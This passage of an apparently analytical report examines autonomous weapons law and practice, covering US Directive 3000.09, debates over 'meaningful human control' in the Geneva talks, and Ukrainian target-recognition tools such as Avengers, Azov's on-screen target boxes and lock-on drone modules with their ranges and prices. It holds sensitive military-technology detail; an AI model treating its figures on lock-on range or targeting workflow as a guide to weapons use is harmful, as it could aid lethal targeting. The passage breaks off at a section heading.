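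More specific rules limit what the commander can leave to the weapon. Testing must give the department confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If an operator meant an American drone to attack a convoy on the open road, but the drone lost the convoy and found it again in a village, the drone would need further input from the operator before striking. If jamming had cut the link, it would have to end the attack.

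Most autonomous weapons also need the senior review. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then, the department must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

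An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. This provides a test for when retrained software needs another review, which Article 36 leaves open, although people can still disagree about what is substantial. Under this rule, a Ukrainian team that retrained its model after each change in Russian camouflage might often need a new review.

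Besides semi-autonomous weapons, three kinds of autonomous weapon can skip the senior review:

- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people).
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
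- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer.

A supervised gun that shoots down drones diving at a staffed base would be exempt from review, unless it also selected the soldiers attacking the base as targets. A drone that hunts for trucks by itself and blows them up is not exempt, even if it attacks only objects, because it is not defending anything and its force is kinetic.

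The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a condition that most of Ukraine's war would meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Disputes over the directive

The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, which is its critics' main objection. Human Rights Watch objected that it does nothing to curb the spread of these weapons, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argued that it could make them easier to develop. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, agrees that the directive bans none of them but points out that it still sets rules. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy,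 but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous". In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the American government argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

Outsiders have little evidence of how rigorous the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In January 2023 an official would not tell civil society groups whether that had changed. There may have been no cases by 2019 because nobody had proposed a weapon that required review, or because the process discouraged people from proposing one. Lawfare reported that some department leaders had taken the review to be a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at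 all.

Another dispute is about what it takes to "select" a target. An article in Just Security questions whether the department's categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups and for new platforms that use AI in new ways. Suppose software finds and ranks forty vehicles, and the operator accepts the top one within a second. Formally, the operator has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous, but the software did nearly all the choosing. The directive requires trained operators and an interface they can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions, but it does not specify how long they must look or what they must see before accepting a target counts as selecting it.

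*Defining Autonomy* (2026), a CSIS paper by Bondar and a colleague, argues that people apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, although software elsewhere may have chosen the target and assigned the drone to it. The paper proposes that "autonomous weapon system" cover any software that can select and engage targets once activated, including software that commands other weapons. The current text makes this difficult because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Paragraph 25, which refers to weapons and components "operating together", may already cover such software if the combination can kill without an operator stepping in.

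## Meaningful human control as a test

An operator who takes one second to accept the top vehicle on a software-ranked list has still formally selected the target under Directive 3000.09, and the click would probably also take the attack outside paragraph 25. Supporters of meaningful human control doubt that such a click is enough. They want people to keep enough knowledge, time and power over each attack to really decide it themselves, so they assess the quality of human involvement as well as whether there is any.

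This test can give a different result from the other two standards. A pilot might steer an FPV drone by hand into a blurred shape in the fog, knowing only that someone on the radio called it a truck. The drone is not autonomous, but the pilot has little idea what it is about to hit. By contrast, a ship's crew might switch on an automatic gun for two minutes while missiles approach over empty sea. The gun selects each missile itself, but the crew knows fairly well what it will shoot at.

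### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. In March 2012, the group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy, set that ban within a broader legal duty to keep "individual attacks" under meaningful human control. This duty can apply to any weapon, so it doesn't require states to define a type of machine first, as a ban does.

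The British government had already said that people would always control its weapons, and the word "meaningful" was a response to assurances like this. Article 36 (2015) argued that control must involve more than someone pressing a button when a computer prompts them. On its website, Article 36 calls for legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

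The last three words of that description limit how much one decision can cover. If a commander could treat a month of drone strikes along a whole front as one attack, a single decision at the start would cover hundreds of strikes on targets that nobody had yet seen. But others soon dropped the reference to attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks, and urged people to specify which they meant.

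Some campaigners also use the phrase to define the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, people must judge the quality of the human role before they can decide whether a drone is an autonomous weapon.

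### What the person in control needs

*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), which draws on work with the political scientist Heather Roff, sets out four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the setting in which they will use it. People must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene, and someone must be accountable.

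*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, proposed a somewhat less demanding version. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully. The weapon must also be designed and tested to be controllable, and operators must be properly trained. The primer does not require a person to be able to stop every weapon after launch.

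Horowitz and Scharre were wary of holding new weapons to a standard that old ones never met. Soldiers have long fired artillery at places they couldn't see, and a crew that launches a homing missile may be unable to recall it. Horowitz and Scharre also noted that some supporters of meaningful human control saw it as a way of designing and using weapons so that people could follow existing law, while others wanted it to be a new legal principle in its own right.

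In the earlier example, the pilot picks the rear truck on the road and loses the video link 250 metres before impact. This would probably meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions if the pilot had good reason to think the truck was military and knew how often the guidance drifts onto the wrong vehicle. Moyes's condition about intervention is harder to meet, because nobody can call the drone off after the link fails. But at 100 km/h the drone flies alone for only nine seconds, and little is likely to change in that time. The same loss of contact would be far more serious if the drone then searched the road for half an hour.

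### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) looked for a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

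The "tracking" condition for meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hit trucks on a road but would never want it to hit one carrying wounded soldiers. If the drone's software recognises only the outline of a truck, it will attack either way. The system fails the condition because the commander's reason for sparing the wounded doesn't affect what the drone does.

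The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A drone could fail this condition even with a complete log of who launched it. For example, the developer might know that the software confuses buses with trucks but have no say in the attack, while the pilot who orders the attack doesn't know about the error.

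Neither condition requires anyone to watch the drone in flight. In principle, a machine could satisfy the tracking condition better than a tired pilot with a two-second video lag, if it reliably held fire when its commander would want it to. That reliability is difficult to show because a commander's reasons for calling off an attack include surrender, injury and the unexpected arrival of civilians, which are much harder to recognise in a video image than a truck is.

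### Limits set before launch

Military planners need something more practical than a theory of responsibility. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They grouped possible controls into three kinds:

- Limits on the weapon's use, including the types of target, the area in which it operates and how long it runs.
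- Controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones.
- Arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

These controls can partly substitute for one another. Suppose a drone loses contact with its pilot and searches a road for trucks, and about six civilian vehicles an hour use that road. On average, the drone will come across one civilian vehicle in ten minutes and twelve in two hours. If nobody can supervise the search, a short time limit gives the software fewer chances to make a mistake. But even one mistake could kill a family, and the limit doesn't make the software any better at recognising civilian vehicles.

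The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also centres its definition of an autonomous weapon on what the user does not know. In its 2021 position, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike itself when its sensor data match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

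The Red Cross definition probably covers more than the UN description in paragraph 25. If a pilot identifies a convoy and the drone attacks any one vehicle in it, the attack falls outside the UN description but seems to fit the Red Cross definition, because the pilot has not chosen the specific vehicle and a match with a target profile may still trigger the strike. Both texts cover a drone that searches for any truck, but neither should cover an attack on a particular truck that a pilot has picked on screen.

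The ICRC wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Since 2021 it has called for bans on those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It gave its reasons for the second ban in a December 2025 position paper. In an August 2026 working paper, it again found it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It was concerned about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expected that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

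The proposed text would ban lethal autonomous weapons that are designed or used to be triggered by people's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Because of the words "or used", the ban could apply to a small drone that a unit had set to look for soldiers, even if the manufacturer had built it to attack vehicles.

The ICRC's proposal to limit all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature" addresses a different problem, which is that some objects are lawful targets only while they are used for military purposes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying only civilians. An autonomous weapon that recognises the bus by its shape cannot detect the change. A drone looking for trucks would have the same problem, since soldiers and farmers may use the same model. The ICRC's rule would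 allow "tank" as a target type, but probably not "truck" unless the profile picked out a distinctly military vehicle.

The restriction to military objectives by nature was in the December 2025 rolling text but was no longer in the draft report by July 2026. The proposed ban on targeting people is also still being debated. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called for states to revisit the ban urgently.

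### The diplomatic wording

The ICRC still uses the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", as the title of its November statement to states shows (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Geneva drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means that the kind and amount of control needed depend on the circumstances. A weapon that defends a ship in open water might need less supervision than a drone above a road that civilians use. Delegates were still arguing over the term in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

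An early version of the chair's text was fairly strict. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* instead states context-appropriate human control and judgement as a requirement, along with measures to put it into practice.

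In the last week of talks, the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgement". "Human" had previously applied to both nouns, but could now be read as applying only to "judgement". Portugal insisted that control is inherently human. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended applying "human" to both nouns. The United Kingdom supported the new order. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force may need. Software that stops a weapon from leaving its permitted area would presumably be another part.

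Israel had objected that the old phrase, as a single concept, encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Canada's delegate thought judgement came first, because people use it to decide how much control an attack needs and whether to exercise that control directly or indirectly, before or during the attack.

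An Irish proposal would have gone further by requiring people to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate thought this contradicted the idea of autonomy, citing air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The objection is strong for air defence but weaker for a drone that spends half an hour looking for trucks, because a person would have time to intervene as long as the link held.

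Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary and already very general, since they set no maximum area or operating time. It added that some required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user do it. Bangladesh worried that wording such as "include inter alia" would make safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which would have limited how many times a weapon could strike based on one human decision.

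A few days after the group adopted its report, the chair said that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair said it also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, lists relevant measures, and requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

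One of the measures seems to concern who may change a weapon's mission. On the day of adoption, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. That evening, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. It also did not accept that "control and human judgement" set a new legal standard or required constant, direct control at every phase.

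On Türkiye's reading, a drone that searches a stretch of road for trucks could satisfy the requirement if a person had chosen the road and the target type. Whether that is enough would then depend on what existing law requires of the attack. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean newsweekly Hankyoreh 21, reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped and that the safety catch was off. This overstates the change, because the report does require control and human judgement. But Austria also complained that important paragraphs had been removed, and the remaining text leaves states a lot of room to decide what control involves.

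### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 never claimed the term was precise. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked states to work out at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. In 2026, Panama's delegate replied that the issue was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion. Other legal standards are also open-ended. Commanders have to judge what precautions are "feasible" and what civilian harm is "excessive", and the American directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. Still, those older terms have decades of military practice behind them. The literature on meaningful human control has produced a reasonably stable list of factors to consider, but no agreed minimum for any of them.

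The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" for a different reason. In a 2018 working paper on human–machine interaction, its government argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. It cared more about whether machines helped carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A guided weapon that automatically corrects its course may leave the operator less to do by hand but bring the result closer to what the operator intended.

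This objection to Article 36 is much weaker than it first appears, because both sides use the example of a person who presses a button when a computer recommends it. In the American view, that person has control but isn't exercising judgement, while Article 36 says the control isn't meaningful. They disagree over what happens after a sound initial decision. Under the American approach, a commander's judgement can cover an attack in which the weapon later chooses the target. Article 36 wants human legal and moral reasoning about each attack, which is hard to reconcile with a long search for targets that nobody has seen.

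The ICRC's delegate told the Geneva meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A drone that flies its last nine seconds alone, with no radio link, towards a truck on an empty road could meet that standard. Constant video supervision might not be enough if the operator had no idea who was in the truck.

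Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, questions whether the test should focus on the operator at all. In her example of a conventional air strike, a fighter pilot receives a target that others have chosen and releases a guided bomb at its coordinates, perhaps without seeing what is there. The strike might fail the test if it were judged only by what the pilot knows. But analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders have worked on it beforehand, so control is spread over the whole targeting process. Ekelhof concludes that people should study that process before deciding what a new technology changes.

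Several versions of the test can accommodate this. The tracing condition, for example, can be met by a responsible person anywhere in design or use. Spreading control causes a problem, however, if each person assumes that somebody else checked the target. It also helps only when the earlier work concerns the target that the weapon eventually hits. An air force may spend days studying the building it plans to strike. A drone team that sends its weapon to find any truck on a road may have studied the road carefully, but no one in the team has examined the truck.

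Supporters also insist on an identifiable human role so that someone can be held accountable. The law of armed conflict puts obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as a Reuters report carried by ThePrint noted in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign that Article 36 helped to found, maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that a key component of such control is users' functional understanding of the weapon. A court can hold a commander responsible for recklessly launching a weapon that nobody understands. It is harder to hold anyone responsible if everyone involved behaved reasonably and the weapon still attacked something that none of them had foreseen.

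### Questions to ask about a strike

The different versions set no common pass mark, but they overlap enough to suggest five questions for any of the Ukrainian tools:

1. What did the people who decided on the attack know about the target, its surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail?
2. Did they have time to think about this and refuse, and how old was their information when the weapon struck?
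3. What limits did they set on targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and could the weapon keep to them?
4. Could a person still stop the attack, and what would the weapon do if the link failed?
5. Who understood the weapon and the decision well enough to answer for the result?

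## Software that marks targets in drone video for a person to judge

Ukraine's least contentious target recognition tools only find and mark vehicles or soldiers in drone video, and a person decides what to do about them. One form helps people who watch reconnaissance video, and the other helps pilots of strike drones.

### Reconnaissance video in Delta

Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield system, is built around a live map of friendly and enemy positions that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, also lists sharing intelligence, coordinating drone flights and targeting among Delta's uses. A module called Vezha streams video from drones, and the ministry's Avengers software searches those streams for enemy equipment.

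According to CSIS, volunteers started Avengers in 2022, training models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. The models were useful while Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine, but much less useful after the columns retreated. The team switched to drone footage, in which objects vary far more in size, angle and sharpness. It found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

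The software marks each object it finds in the picture and labels its type, such as a tank or an artillery piece. CSIS also describes algorithms that move a video up the analysts' queue if it shows fighting or troop movements, and down if it shows empty fields. Several analysts can watch the same stream and log what they find, and their entries appear on the map with screenshots and details. When CSIS wrote, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

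In September 2024, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* presented Avengers as a way for operators to decide faster and make fewer mistakes when tired. By August 2026, the system was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month and detecting 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says the system detects a piece of equipment in 2.2 seconds.

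The 70% figure is the share of real targets that the software finds. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate. If a hundred Russian vehicles are in view, the software marks seventy and misses thirty. If it also marks thirty other objects, such as tractors, civilian cars and burnt-out wrecks, three in every ten of its marks are wrong, but the detection rate is still 70%.

### Boxes on the pilot's screen

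The other form shows the marks to the person who will carry out the attack. In late 2025 the German newspaper Bild analysed strike videos that the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard had published from around Dobropillia, near Pokrovsk. According to benborges.xyz's summary of the analysis, *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, the software draws green boxes around potential targets and purple ones around those it has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the target turns red. The software can follow several objects at once, and the operator can put the most important first.

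A Ukrainian source who works on deploying drones confirmed to Bild that the footage was genuine. The source thought the software was "real AI" only up to a point, and said that specialists preferred the term "advanced computer vision". Sergey Sumlenny, who directs the European Resilience Initiative Center in Berlin, told Bild that Ukrainian units were not flying fully automatic strike missions at that stage because the front line was too chaotic and a drone might hit friendly equipment.

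The videos are fairly good evidence of how pilots used the software in those strikes, but weaker evidence of what it could do, because a viewer who sees a pilot click on a box can't tell whether the drone would have attacked without the click. Azov also chose which videos to publish.

### From a video frame to a strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone is filming a farm track behind the Russian lines, and Avengers marks a shape under some trees as an artillery piece. An analyst decides that the shape is a gun and not a trailer or a decoy, and logs it on the map. A commander sees the entry, decides that the gun is worth attacking with a drone, and assigns a team. The team's pilot flies the drone to the trees, finds the gun and attacks it. If the analyst, the commander or the pilot is unconvinced, the strike doesn't happen.

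*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a more formal version of this sequence in NATO doctrine. Staff move a target through a series of lists as they check the intelligence on it, whether striking it is legal, and its priority. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the target others approved.

On the Azov pilot's screen, much of this work falls to one person. The table shows who carries out each step.

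| Step | Avengers in Delta | Boxes on the pilot's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Software marks the object; an analyst checks and logs it | Software draws a box; the pilot looks at it |
| Select | A commander chooses it for attack | The pilot approves it with the cursor |
| Engage | A drone pilot or gun crew attacks | The pilot attacks, perhaps with guidance that finishes the flight |

### Under the three standards

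Paragraph 25 requires "one or more weapons", so Avengers alone does not fit, and neither does an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose video it analyses.

The Azov drones carry explosives, so whether they fit the description depends on the pilot's click. If the drone cannot attack until the pilot approves a target, it does not select and engage targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The pilot has also determined the specific target, so the second sentence of sub-paragraph (a) puts the attack outside the description, even if the drone has another mode that needs no approval.

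Directive 3000.09 leads to the same conclusion. It does not cover the unarmed reconnaissance drone. A strike drone that finishes the flight by itself after the operator's click is semi-autonomous under the directive, if its users intend it to work only that way, and the directive allows such a weapon to do what the coloured boxes do. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". A green box only identifies a potential target, and the operator decides to attack it by clicking.

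Meaningful human control is harder to judge. In the Delta example, three people look at the target or at evidence about it, and they may have time to compare sources. CSIS describes operators flying drones to a location to check reports from Griselda, another program linked to Delta that analyses messages and intercepted calls. But a map entry may be twenty minutes old when the drone arrives. The Azov pilot has live video, but perhaps only a few seconds, one camera and a box that marks a truck without showing whether it is Russian or Ukrainian. Either arrangement can give people real control but may fail to do so in a particular strike.

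### When people look only at the boxes

All these results depend on the assumption that a person selects the target. That assumption is harder to accept if the person looks only at what the software has marked.

Sari describes selection as a gradual narrowing, which supports the argument that the software has in effect selected the targets. Avengers applies criteria to everything in the video, and a person may never examine most of what it leaves unmarked. An analyst may not open a feed that the algorithm has moved down the queue. The software has therefore done most of the narrowing by the time a person chooses. Sari also observes that automation in some targeting systems may narrow the operator's decision to "one of confirmation".

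According to CSIS, automated analysis takes a lot of computing power, so the Vezha team kept its slower after-the-fact analysis for the hardest footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video. This is a sensible use of resources, but it is troubling because a person is least able to check the software's results on that footage.

The main reply is that a person who can refuse a marked target is still making a choice, since marking an object does not by itself cause an attack. An infantry scout who reports one tank and misses another also narrows the commander's options, but few people would say the scout selected the target. If filtering counted as selecting, so would almost all reconnaissance, and the definitions would no longer distinguish a camera from a weapon that chooses its own targets.

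The software's two kinds of mistake also have different effects. A Russian truck that it misses probably survives. If it marks a farmer's truck by mistake, a person must still accept the mark before the farmer is in danger.

This reply is mostly right about the definitions, but it understates the harm that missed targets can cause. Additional Protocol I requires commanders who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the software marks a gun beside a farmhouse but misses another in an open field. A commander who orders a strike on the first gun without knowing about the safer choice has probably not broken the rule, but the software has affected the outcome in a way that no later refusal can correct.

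A pilot who concentrates on the boxes may also miss what is outside them. The ministry's list of targets in the Avengers training data includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, but not civilians. Software built to detect military targets need not mark a family walking past one, so a person has to check the rest of the picture.

The reply is weakest when the person cannot see the target. Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an admiring description of battlefield AI: you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it. A pilot who approves that square has selected a target under both definitions, but knows almost nothing about the object and has really decided whether to trust the software.

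Meaningful human control is most useful here, because it depends on what the person knew and could still do. If a reconnaissance crew has watched the same vehicle for ten minutes and described it to the pilot, the square merely shows where it is. If nobody has seen it, the pilot should hold off. At 100 km/h a drone takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, so there is often time to get a better look and turn away, provided that the video link lasts and the pilot has not already handed over the flight. (What the drone does after such a handover is a question about lock-on.)

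Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, so it continues until someone or something has identified that target. Accepting the software's box without looking at the target, when looking was feasible, would be hard to reconcile with that duty, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

One practical check on whether people are judging the software's marks is how often they reject them. If 30 of every 100 marks are wrong and people approve 95, at least 25 of those approvals are mistakes. A unit with figures like these would still have a person approving targets, but that person would catch few of the software's errors. The ministry publishes the software's detection rate, but the number of marks its analysts reject would be better evidence of human judgement.

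### Delta and the strike drone as one system

So far the reconnaissance software and the strike drone have been separate systems, but Delta exists largely to connect them. *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026) reports that US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told a Senate committee in May that Delta fully integrates every drone, sensor and strike platform into a single network. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reposted the clip of Driscoll's remarks. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and components "operating together", so perhaps the whole network should be classified as one system. Sari raises a similar worry about networks in general, when their parts divide the steps of an attack between them.

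Delta can arguably be left out of the weapon system. According to Sari, armed forces generally take a weapon system to mean the weapon plus the equipment directly necessary for it to work. A strike drone can fly and explode without a detection from Avengers, so Delta would probably not have met the "functionally integrated" wording in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS. The adopted wording is looser, and when a reconnaissance drone finds a gun for a strike drone to attack, the two drones are operating together in any ordinary sense.

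But even if Delta, Avengers and the strike drone are one combination, to be an autonomous weapon it must also be able to identify, select and engage a target without its operators stepping in. In the farm-track example it cannot, because an analyst logs the gun, a commander orders the strike and a pilot carries it out. Sari draws a similar line between decision-support software and autonomous weapons. With decision-support software, at least one layer of human decision separates the software's output from physical force.

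Ukraine could automate much of the chain without removing that layer. Avengers could put its detections on the map without an analyst. Software could then recommend which gun to hit first and which drone to send, as CSIS expected such tools to do soon. It could also launch the drone and fly it to the farm track. The combination would remain outside paragraph 25 as long as the drone waited at the track until a person had chosen the gun for attack, although each change would leave that person with less independent information.

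Avengers would be part of an autonomous weapon if its detections became attack orders without anyone's approval. If it marked the gun and assigned a drone to it, and the drone struck, the combination would have identified, selected and engaged the target by itself, even though the recognition software was in a data centre and the explosive was on a drone. Under the directive, the connected system would also be autonomous if officials treated it as one weapon system.

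According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets. The same page describes a new Defence AI Center, A1, intended to help speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. Faster messages between an analyst and a pilot would speed up this sequence without affecting whether the drones count as autonomous weapons. Removing the pilot's approval would also speed it up, but would change the classification.

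The ministry also lets companies train drone software on the Avengers data. It names two common uses: drones that finish an attack after an operator has acquired the target, and drones that enter an area, detect a target on their own and act "in accordance with the mission logic". Much the same ability to recognise a tank can therefore end up in a tool that leaves the judgement to a person and in one that may not. Delta need not operate together with those drones in any attack, so shared training data does not make it part of them.

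Some drones can both mark a target and attack it, without a network to link the two steps. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) quotes the ministry on drones whose software identifies an air defence launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and adjusts the controls for a precise dive. If no person chose the target beforehand, the drone has made the selection that the Azov pilot makes with a cursor.

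## Drones that lock on to a target a person has picked

On most Ukrainian FPV drones with recognition software, the pilot still chooses the target and the software only flies the last stretch. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking that good digital cameras have had for years, where the photographer picks a subject and the camera follows it. Lock-on has become common, but The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that drones under full human control were still far more numerous at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds.

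### From the pilot's choice to the strike

CSIS describes the sequence for the VGI-9, one of the most widely used modules. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged picture in one corner. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which has no target and holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and the drone flies itself towards the chosen point. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the link lasts, for example towards a tank's thinner armour, but the drone carries on without the pilot if the link fails.

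The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, showed CSIS its lock-on system. The pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed-in part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, which they can lose when the target drives through a shadow or behind a tree. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's software can recognise the target itself despite such interruptions. This makes the lock more reliable, but it also gives the drone some ability to recognise targets of that kind, which matters if it loses the one the pilot picked.

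A New York Times journalist watched a crew use lock-on near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with hand-flown drones. For the third attempt, the crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The navigator checked the picture against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building, and the pilot flipped the switch to lock on. The drone lost its link on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone.

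### Prices, numbers and distances

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module costs between $50 and $100, according to CSIS. A complete FPV drone fitted with one sold for 18,500 hryvnias (roughly $450), according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that by December 2026, hundreds of thousands of combat drones carried cameras or autonomy modules from the two companies, which were merging. Some of these drones had only a camera, so fewer can lock on. More than 70 military units used the autonomy systems.

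Litnarovych, in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*, gives the TFL-1's range as the last 500 metres of the flight. By July 2026 the pilot could lock on from up to a kilometre away, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026).

NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules to units at the front by the end of 2025. The New York Times reports that the first versions could lock on from 400 metres, and that the summer 2025 version could do so from 2,000 metres.

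The largest foreign-supplied system is probably Skynode S, made by Auterion, which is based in Virginia and Munich. Auterion began delivering 50,000 Ukrainian-built Shrike drones fitted with it in July 2026 (Auterion, 2026). A defence source told Janes (2026) that the German government is paying. The price is about $2,050 a drone, including ground stations and overheads, so it isn't quite comparable with the $450 drone's (Sawers, 2026). The Pentagon had already paid for 33,000 Auterion kits under a $50 million contract, according to a Financial Times story carried by Euromaidan Press. Auterion's chief executive told RBC-Ukraine that a drone with Skynode could track a moving target from up to a kilometre away.

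### How much lock-on improves the odds

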